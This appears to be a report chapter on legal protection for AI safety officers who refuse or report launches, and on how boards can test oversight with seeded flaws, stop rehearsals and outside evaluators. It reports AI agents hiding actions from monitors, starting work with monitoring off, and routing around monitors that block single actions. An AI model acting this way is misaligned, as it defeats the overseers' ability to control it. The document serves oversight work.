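Until a legislature creates a protected office, a safety officer who opposes a launch has to rely on whistleblower laws. These forbid retaliation, which means dismissing, demoting or otherwise harming an employee for speaking up. Most protect people for passing on information. Refusing to sign doesn't by itself pass on information, so it gets the least protection even though it is the closest thing to a veto.

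### Refusing, objecting and reporting

Suppose a safety officer works in San Francisco for a large AI developer. On Monday she refuses to sign the risk assessment for a new agent because tests suggest it could escape the company's control. On Tuesday she sends her manager the test results and argues for a delay. On Friday the launch is still going ahead, so she sends the results to California's attorney general.

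Four sets of rules could matter to her. SB 53 added whistleblower protection for AI safety staff to California's Labor Code. Section 1102.5 of the same code protects employees in every industry. The EU's Whistleblower Directive would apply if she did the job under a European contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill before the US Congress.

| Rules | Refusing to sign | Objecting to her manager | Reporting to an authority |
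|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No express protection | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Protected on the same conditions |
| Section 1102.5 | Protected only if signing would involve her in breaking a law | Protected if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law | Protected on the same condition |
| EU Directive | No express protection | Protected if she reasonably believes the company is breaching the AI Act | Protected on the same condition |
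| US bill, not yet law | No express protection | Would protect her if she reasonably believes there is a breach of federal law or a serious danger that the company has mishandled | Would protect her on the same conditions |

If a company dismisses a reviewer who reported a danger and refused to sign, it will probably say that she refused to do her job. Under SB 53 (text at FindLaw), she first has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The statute doesn't settle whether her refusal is an independent reason if she refused because of the same danger she reported. She can improve her position by giving her manager written reasons when she refuses, since these can count as a disclosure even if the refusal doesn't.

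Section 1102.5 bars employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would violate a law or regulation. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, a launch that violates the company's framework may also break state law, and a reviewer's refusal to sign would then be protected. This depends on how the company wrote its framework. If it covers only outside releases, she could not make the same argument about a dangerous internal test. The statute also sets a stricter standard for refusals than for reports. A report is protected if the employee reasonably believes the company is breaking a law, but a refusal is protected only if taking part "would result in" a violation, so she could lose if her belief was reasonable but wrong.

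American trucking law lets a driver refuse to drive if he reasonably fears that the vehicle's condition will seriously injure him or the public, provided that he has asked his employer to fix it and the employer hasn't. An equivalent for AI would protect a safety officer who refused to sign off on a launch because she reasonably feared serious harm, provided that she had first asked for a fix. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding a right of refusal to the federal bill, but only for orders that an employee reasonably believes would break federal law or a state law on AI. Even with that amendment, the bill would not protect the safety officer if the launch was dangerous but legal.

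### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 specially protects "covered employees", whom the text on FindLaw defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for AI companies or that its activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

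A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

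SB 53's danger provision is hard to use for early warnings. An employee who saw OpenAI's agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 would have had good reason to worry. But to rely on the provision, she would have needed reasonable cause to connect the message board with a possible disaster on the scale the law requires. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, while New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

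Large developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

The quarterly report gives directors information that the chief executive can't lawfully withhold. But if the company shares reports only at the end of each 13-week quarter, and concerns arrive evenly, directors see a concern six and a half weeks after it is raised, on average. Companies can't be expected to delay many launches that long. The board committee could ask to see urgent reports immediately, since the statute sets only a minimum.

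LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. If somebody discovers who she is and a court thinks her fear was sincere but unreasonable, she could lose her job and have no claim under this part of the law, even though she followed the procedure correctly.

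### People and dangers left out

The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered contractors as well as employees, according to California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was protected. The final law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee.

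Outside evaluators have even less protection. Apollo Research employs the people it sends to work inside OpenAI, so they aren't OpenAI's "covered employees" under SB 53. Gitau and colleagues find the same problem in the federal bill, which covers a company's employees and contractors but not the staff of a partner organisation that tests its models. They propose protecting anyone whom a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

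Employees outside the safety team can use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53, but they may not be able to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. LawAI expects the definition to include most people whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could read it more narrowly. Favouring specialists makes some sense because they are better placed to tell a real danger from a confusing test result, but an engineer who finds the problem first may have to persuade a specialist to report it.

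Some large dangers also fall outside the definition. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths through separate conversations over several months, the deaths might not count as a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count as the model acting without oversight, however much damage it does.

### European protection since August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. Legal protection for these reports starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but some member states may be slow to implement it for the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

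Under the Directive, a person who reports a breach needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. If she then suffers harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The Directive also protects people who go public in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 and the American bill do not protect people who go to the press.

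The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose AI models. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. It reports back on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, which is long enough for a company to launch a model.

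AIWI, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, notes that the protection covers people whose contracts are under EU law. So the officer in San Francisco could send her report to Brussels, but the Directive would not stop her employer from dismissing her for it. The report must also concern a breach, and companies can't yet breach the duties for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed to December 2027 and later. The person who tested a model can also be worried about it even if it complies with the AI Act.

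### The bill in Congress

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill some of these gaps. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports about security weaknesses that could let somebody steal advanced AI. It also protects reports of "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law.

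Gitau and colleagues argue that the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would require an employee to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. A company could then cite almost any response, such as a meeting or another test, to argue that she was not entitled to protection. The wording might encourage people to let the company fix a problem before they report it. But the bill protects reasonable beliefs, and courts would have to decide how much weight to give an employee's belief that the response was too weak.

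Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay and compensation. No employment contract could waive these rights. However, the bill covers only breaches of federal law, and the most specific American duties on AI safety are in state laws. An employee who reported that her company had ignored the framework it published under SB 53 would have to rely mainly on California's protection.

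Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the House version went to a committee in May 2025 and by 26 November 2026 had not reached markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

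### Exit agreements and equity

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity (a financial stake in the company) that they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake.

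After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company soon told former employees that it would not do so, and released them from their promises not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. But even without being enforced, the clause gave a former employee with most of her savings in OpenAI equity a strong reason to keep quiet as long as she thought the company might use it.

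The dispute helped produce the laws described above. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover risks that were still legal. The National Whistleblower Center notes that anonymous OpenAI employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that year about restrictive agreements. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives such agreements as a reason for his bill.

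Company policies have improved since then. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and the version of its *Preparedness Framework* still in use in 2026 tells employees to report suspected violations under that policy. Anthropic promised in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that its agreements would not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. These promises depend on the companies keeping them, but SB 53 made part of them compulsory from January 2026 by banning contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. The law doesn't give employees a general right to share confidential information with colleagues elsewhere or with journalists.

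Equity can keep people quiet even without a special clause, because it usually vests over several years and a dismissed employee loses the unvested part. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44–57% of it in equity. The federal bill would provide double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about how to treat equity.

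Suppose an engineer is paid half in cash and half in equity, and a court counts only the cash as back pay. If the equity keeps its original value, doubling the cash replaces all the pay she lost. But if the equity has quadrupled by the time she wins, she has lost 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times her original pay, and the doubled cash covers only 40% of that. People on work visas have more to lose, because dismissal can also end their right to stay in the country.

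### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was not good enough to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said he sent the memo to some directors after a security incident, and that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for doing so. According to Aschenbrenner, the company later told him that the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of warning him again.

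OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the company. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

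Aschenbrenner accepts that he shared the document, so the main question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for that alone. Under the federal bill, he would need to show only that his memo contributed to the decision. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. His warning about theft closely fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability. The bill would not have protected sending the document to outside researchers, so OpenAI could still have won by proving that it treated other leaks the same way.

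In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were unrelated to her dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this signals to the remaining staff that objecting is risky. Colleagues would draw that lesson even if OpenAI's account is true, because they see the timing but not the evidence.

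### How often retaliation claims succeed

The AI laws are too new to have produced useful statistics, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, has a longer record. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly examined every decision the US Department of Labor made on these claims in the law's first three years, more than 700 of them. Only 3.6% of employees won at the initial stage, and 6.5% won on appeal within the department.

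The 96% figure doesn't show how many good claims failed, because some claims were surely weak and companies may have settled many of the strong ones. But Moberly found that officials had interpreted the law too strictly and sometimes misapplied it. Gitau and colleagues report that by 2010 the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company itself. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries. A dispute about who counts as a "covered employee" could similarly exclude people from SB 53.

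A more recent case shows how long a claim can take. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, had to certify that his published research was independent and reflected his own views. He told his manager that traders were pressing him to change it, and UBS dismissed him in 2012. A jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove that UBS intended to retaliate. In February 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, the appeals court ordered a new trial because of a separate error in the jury instructions.

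Suppose a safety officer was fired for refusing to sign off on an AI model and won his case within a year. The money would compensate him, and the prospect of paying it might make his employer more careful. But by then his successor would have signed, and the model would have been in use for months. Getting his job back would give him a say only over the next model.

SB 53 partly addresses the delay by letting a court issue a temporary order when there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation has occurred. The court must consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak, and the order stays in force during an appeal. A quick order could reinstate a dismissed officer before the launch. Management could still ask someone else to sign, because the statute protects her job without making her refusal binding.

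The fine for retaliation is also small. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a frontier developer counts as large. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, but the employee has to be willing to bring one.

### Personal liability for the person who signs

Whistleblower law is meant to make refusing to sign less risky. A legislature could also make signing riskier by holding the safety officer personally liable for a bad approval. Two cases involving cybersecurity chiefs show how this might work.

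Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements. Sullivan kept the theft from the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating an earlier breach. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in March 2025.

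The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in 2023. It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security before and after Russian hackers compromised its software. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had spent two years as a defendant.

Neither man was accused of honestly approving a system that turned out to be unsafe. Their cases give an officer a reason to refuse to sign a false statement, which is useful because she may be pressured to describe a doubtful test as a pass. But they give her much less reason to refuse when the evidence is genuinely uncertain.

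What if the law did punish bad approvals? The earlier calculation of when a safety officer does better by refusing can include this. As before, *q* is the probability she gives to the model being unsafe, *b* the chance that her refusal works, and *r* × *W* the expected cost to her of losing the job. Let *F* be the cost to her of being held liable, and *v* the chance of that if she signs and the model proves unsafe. She does better by refusing if

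*b* × [*q* × *L* − (1 − *q*) × *D*] + *q* × *v* × *F* > *r* × *W*.

Suppose her expected gain from stopping the release (the part in square brackets) is again worth 10, her refusal is certain to work, and the right-hand side is 20. Without liability, the left-hand side is 10, so she approves. If *q* is 10%, *v* is 50% and *F* is 300, liability adds 15, which raises the left-hand side to 25, so she refuses.

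However, she can also protect herself by signing and attaching pages of warnings. If the warnings cut *v* to 10%, liability adds only 3, the left-hand side falls to 13, and she does better by signing. The launch then goes ahead despite the warnings. The liability term also doesn't depend on *b*, so an officer whose refusals never stop anything may still refuse to put her objection on record. Liability strengthens a veto only if the officer already has one and courts ignore warnings she wrote merely to protect herself.

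People may write less if their internal records can be used as evidence against them or their company. The SEC used SolarWinds' internal presentations about its weak security as evidence that its public statements were misleading. An officer who expects a lawyer to read her messages may raise her most serious concerns by phone, which leaves the board committee with fewer records to check.

Companies can cover much of the cost through indemnity, a promise to pay an officer's legal bills and other losses. Delaware law allows this if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests or at least not harming them. If her defense succeeds, the company generally must pay her legal costs. Directors' and officers' insurance can pay when the company can't, but policies usually exclude proven fraud. Their definition of "officer" may also exclude someone who is an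 officer only in her job title.

Indemnity weakens the incentive to refuse because it reduces *F*. If it cuts *F* from 300 to 100 in the example, liability adds 5 instead of 15, and the officer signs without needing to attach warnings. But without indemnity, few qualified people would take the job, and those who did might refuse far too often. A reasonable compromise would indemnify her for honest mistakes, whether she approved or refused, but not for statements she knew were false. The contract should also require the company to pay her legal costs as they arise, even after she leaves. Otherwise, management could threaten to stop paying for her defence when it wanted her signature or her silence.

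## How a board can test whether its oversight works

Legal protection makes it safer for reviewers to refuse, but directors can't tell from a statute or a contract whether those reviewers catch dangerous proposals. Good and bad reviewers can both have low override rates, so the obvious test, counting how often they say no, is not enough on its own.

### What an empty veto record is worth

Suppose a reviewer has considered 30 proposals and rejected none. Let *p* again be the share of proposals with a serious flaw and *d* the share of flawed proposals she catches, and assume that she never rejects a sound one. The chance of an empty record is then

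(1 − *p* × *d*)³⁰.

If 10% of proposals are flawed, a careful reviewer who catches 90% of flaws has about a 6% chance (0.91³⁰) of rejecting none of 30 proposals, while a careless one who catches 5% has about an 86% chance. A board that first thought the two kinds of reviewer equally likely should, after seeing 30 proposals and no rejections, be about 94% sure that its reviewer is careless, because a careless reviewer is about 15 times as likely to produce that result.

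If only 1% of proposals are flawed, the two chances are about 76% and 99%, and the board's suspicion should rise only from 50% to 56%. The board would need about 314 proposals without a rejection to learn as much as it learned from 30 in the first case. At 30 proposals a year, that would take more than ten years.

The board usually doesn't know *p*, and good preparation lowers it. If staff who expect a strict reviewer fix nine flaws in ten before submitting, *p* falls from 10% to 1%, and the strict reviewer's chance of an empty record rises to 76%. Staff who face the careless reviewer don't have that reason to fix flaws first, so her chance stays at 86%. An empty record then does little to help the board tell the two reviewers apart.

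It helps a little to also log the proposals that staff withdrew, the tests they repeated and the conditions they accepted before the final decision. At OpenAI, a count of vetoes would include the committee's two formal requests for delay but miss the delays caused by its requests for information. But no log of objections can include flaws that nobody noticed. To measure those, the board needs some proposals whose flaws it already knows.

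### How a seeded-flaw test works

In a seeded-flaw test, an examiner plants known faults among real cases and counts how many the reviewers catch. The examiner should come from outside the team that prepares the proposals, since people tend to plant faults they would have found themselves.

The examiner starts by choosing faults that would matter if they were real. Past incidents and the company's red lines are good sources. For a proposed model release, she might attach test results from an older version of the model, leave out a safeguard test that the company's framework requires, or claim a failure rate below 0.5% based on only 50 trials. A competent reviewer should be able to find each fault by reading the file or by asking for something missing from it. The examiner writes down in advance what will count as catching each fault, because otherwise a reviewer who sends the file back over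 a spelling mistake might be credited with catching it.

The examiner must then plant the fault without letting it do harm. If the reviewer approves a code change with a hidden back door, the software must stop that change from reaching a working system. A planted release proposal could concern an old model that the company has no plans to launch. At least two people should hold the list of planted cases, so that one of them can reveal the test if a real emergency begins. Board papers need extra care, because directors rely on them and may have to defend their decisions in court. The directors should agree beforehand that the examiner may plant a proposal during the year, and she should tell them which proposal she planted before anyone acts on it or approves the minutes.

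Reviewers may know that tests happen, but they must not know which cases are tests. A planted file should therefore arrive at a normal time, from a normal sender, and with the usual amount of supporting material. Ideally, the colleague who passes it on doesn't know that it's a test either, because he might hint at it without meaning to.

The examiner also needs sound proposals for comparison. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted fault, so the score has to include *f*, the share of sound proposals she rejects. If automated monitors examine proposals before people do, the examiner should record whether a monitor or a person caught each fault, because a system can score well on the quality of its software while its human reviewers catch almost nothing.

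Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults. Their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so they might miss more than half of such faults or only about one in eight. Catching all 20 would be encouraging, though the interval would still extend down to 83%. The examiner would need about 80 faults to estimate a rate near 70% to within ten percentage points.

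She should therefore repeat the test and pool the results. Reviewers learn what planted faults look like, so each round needs new ones. A board shouldn't conclude that oversight has improved if the score rises from 14 to 17 the following year, because chance alone would produce a difference of three or more, up or down, roughly a third of the time.

### What airports and laboratories found

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research point out that American regulators already require tests of this kind in airport security and clinical laboratories. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects images of fictitious weapons onto its screeners' live X-ray feeds. Because the weapons are only images, no one is put at risk when a screener misses one.

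The TSA treats the screeners' scores as sensitive, so the best-known public figure comes from a different kind of test. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators knew how checkpoints worked and were trying to beat them, so the result doesn't show how often screeners miss an ordinary passenger's knife. But daily screening had not revealed a failure rate like that.

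Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside patients' samples, and face sanctions if they do badly. They aren't told the correct results, but staff can generally tell which samples are tests. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone prepared urine samples and had methadone clinics submit them to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients. Individual laboratories' error rates ranged from 5% to 100% on samples containing morphine, and from zero to 100% on those containing cocaine. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. Drug testing has improved since then, but the finding explains why disguising a planted case is as important as choosing it.

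### Planting flaws in go/no-go decisions

In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed using the same method on the largest decisions at AI companies. Each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as whether to start a large training run, use a model internally or shut down a group of agents. An examiner would then plant flawed proposals from AI agents for some of those decisions, and the company would report the share that people overrode. It would also have to disclose any case where an agent made a reserved decision itself.

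Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take over more of its research, but it has not yet listed them. Pistillo and colleagues also found no published test of human reviewers to build on. Chief executives, chief scientists, safety officers and board committees make the go/no-go decisions, so they would have to test themselves and publish the results. That may be one reason nobody has done it.

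The proposed test needs some changes before a board could use it. It counts only overrides of flawed proposals, so a committee could score 100% by refusing everything. It also focuses on proposals that AI agents write, whereas a board mostly hears from executives, whose proposals can also be flawed.

A bigger difficulty is that boards make few such decisions. If a committee considers a dozen releases a year, 20 planted proposals would outnumber the real ones. The board could instead measure detection rates among case reviewers and the safety officer's staff, who make many small decisions, and plant only one proposal a year in its own papers. One proposal is too few to estimate a detection rate, but it would show whether any director had read the appendix.

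### Reconstructing past decisions

A board can also investigate past approvals. It picks three or four at random, since management might suggest the tidiest ones, and asks someone outside the launch team to reconstruct each from dated records. These include drafts of the risk assessment, test results, messages about the launch, the approval and the public announcement. The investigator tries to establish what the reviewer had seen when she signed, and whether any result could still have led her to refuse.

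Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that companies record, for every action an AI system takes, the evidence it used, how uncertain that evidence was at the time, and the policy rule that authorised the action. The same three items would suit a release decision. Without them, an investigator has to rely on memory, and people who know that a launch went well tend to remember being confident.

The clearest sign that oversight has failed is an approval dated before the test results it depended on. Other signs are a launch date the company announced before the review began, reasons added to the file after the decision, and a decision with no name attached, such as the July 2026 restart in OpenAI's published account. The file from a genuine review usually shows objections and changes, such as an early draft with an objection, followed by a changed safeguard and then a signature.

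The investigator should judge the decision in each file before she learns how the model behaved after release, because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was careful or reckless.

### Rehearsing a stop

When a system is already running, the speed of a veto matters as much as the decision. According to OpenAI's account of its chatbot incident in September 2026, it took up to 15 minutes to flag the agent, three more to start a review, and another 2.5 hours to stop the run.

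If the 2.5 hours began when the review did, the whole episode lasted up to 168 minutes, and about 90% of it came after a person had started looking. Halving the time to flag and open the case would have saved at most nine minutes. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 actions in those 2.5 hours. The timings don't show what the reviewer was doing. She may have been unsure what she was seeing, or she may have known within minutes and needed somebody's permission. These problems need different remedies, and a board can use a rehearsal to tell them apart.

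The examiner chooses a real but expendable training run and an inconvenient hour, then sends an alert that looks like any other. She records when someone reads it, when someone decides to stop the run, and when the last process ends. Then she checks that nothing has restarted. If OpenAI's Control Room acts within its promised 35 seconds, most further time savings would have to come from deciding faster.

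The rehearsal has failed if the person on call can't stop the run without consulting the executive who wants it finished, or if the stop command reaches only some of the machines. An examiner should include two complications that Pistillo and colleagues describe. Monitors that block agents usually stop only single actions, and the agent can then look for another way to do the same thing. OpenAI's agents have also started work with monitoring switched off, so at least one rehearsal should involve a run that does not appear on the monitors' screens.

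A board committee should rehearse its own part too, because the power to halt a release is of little use if members can't meet before the launch. Suppose a committee needs three of its five members to make a decision, and each has an independent 70% chance of being reachable within an hour. The committee will be unable to act within the hour about 16% of the time. Letting any two members impose a 48-hour hold would reduce that to about 3%.

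Rehearsals waste computing time, interrupt people's work and may wake them at night. But the company can choose when to hold a rehearsal and which run it affects, which it can't do in a real incident.

### Following one objection to the board

If a committee never hears objections, staff may have none, or their objections may not be reaching it. To find out, the board's examiner picks one safety concern that an employee raised in the past year and traces it upward, noting whom the employee told and when, how each person passed it on, if and when it reached the committee, and what the employee heard back.

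She must choose the objection from the bottom of the organisation, using incident tickets or records from the internal reporting channel. If she starts with objections that directors remember, she will select only those that reached the board. The May 2026 warning about OpenAI's message board, for example, never reached the leaders who handled the July incident.

An objection can fail to reach the board even if nobody tries to suppress it. If it has to pass through four managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the board only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). It may also arrive in a weaker form. "The agent took over a server" can become "we found and fixed an access problem" in two steps, and both sentences are true. The examiner should compare the wording at each stage and check the dates, because an objection that reaches the committee after the launch is too late to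 affect the decision to launch.

This test can expose the employee, so the examiner should either get her consent or choose a closed case whose author everybody already knows. If no employee will agree to the test, the committee has some evidence that its staff do not feel safe.

### Comparing raw results with the summary

Directors usually read a summary, and a summary can mislead them without containing a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the private version that its central estimate was just below two, that this estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator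 implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Brinsa is a commentator describing a document the public can't read. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is also a fair account of an estimate just below two. But the question would seem settled to someone who read only the public sentence, though not to someone who read the private report. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic's directors saw the private version. Kasneci and Kasneci call this kind of change "uncertainty laundering", in which the original doubts about weakly supported results disappear as the results are turned into polished documents.

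To test whether management's summaries are reliable, the board can give the raw test results from one release to an independent expert who hasn't seen management's summary. She lists the five results that would worry her most and writes her own one-page summary. The committee then compares the two summaries. If management's includes four of the five results and gives similar margins of error, it is probably adequate. If it includes only one, or gives every estimate as a single number with no margin of error, the directors have been approving releases based on an edited account. The expert should also check the results against the original list of planned tests.

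### Evaluators inside the companies

Directors lack the time and the skill to do most of this themselves. Six companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord in September 2026, and some of these evaluators now work inside the companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom.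 SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report, needs approval to publish.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI produced the best evidence that such access is useful. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The two found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the patches. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

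Two people found this much in three weeks, which suggests that outside evaluators are effective and that earlier checks were less so. A board's next step would be to read all 61 pages and have the repairs tested by someone other than the engineers who made them. CNA does not report whether OpenAI's safety committee received the full version.

The evaluators' independence has limits. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work. But METR receives access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so one that is too critical may not be invited back. This would matter less if the board committee chose the evaluators and only the committee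 could end their work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found that the company's risk report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was milder. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

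A longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same day. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of its evidence, which included scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

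Readers can't properly check METR's findings because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a few cases, Anthropic had also refused to show METR relevant information. METR had the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish: "We redacted a lot, and I accept that this makes it harder for others." He argued that publishing what is speeding up AI development would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger.

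McCandlish's argument reasonably supports keeping details from the public, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's directors, who have a duty of confidentiality and could read METR's full report of about 100 pages. According to NDTV, he is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. The board has another reason to examine the evidence without relying on him, because he was the company's safety officer explaining why outsiders could not see it.

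Pistillo and colleagues also report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but the check was dropped midway through the assessment. They don't say who decided that or why. The result would have been one of the most useful for a board, because companies can easily promise resources for safety, and the right records make those promises easy to check. When a planned check is dropped, the committee should receive a written reason from both the evaluator and management.

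METR had full access, but it measured how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating and did not test whether anybody at Anthropic could stop a release. A board that wants that tested has to say so in the evaluators' instructions.

### Reviewing a safety case from the outside

Six reviewers had far less access when they examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

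DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To cause such harm, it would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans and to understand its own situation well enough. Tests suggested it lacked at least one of these abilities.

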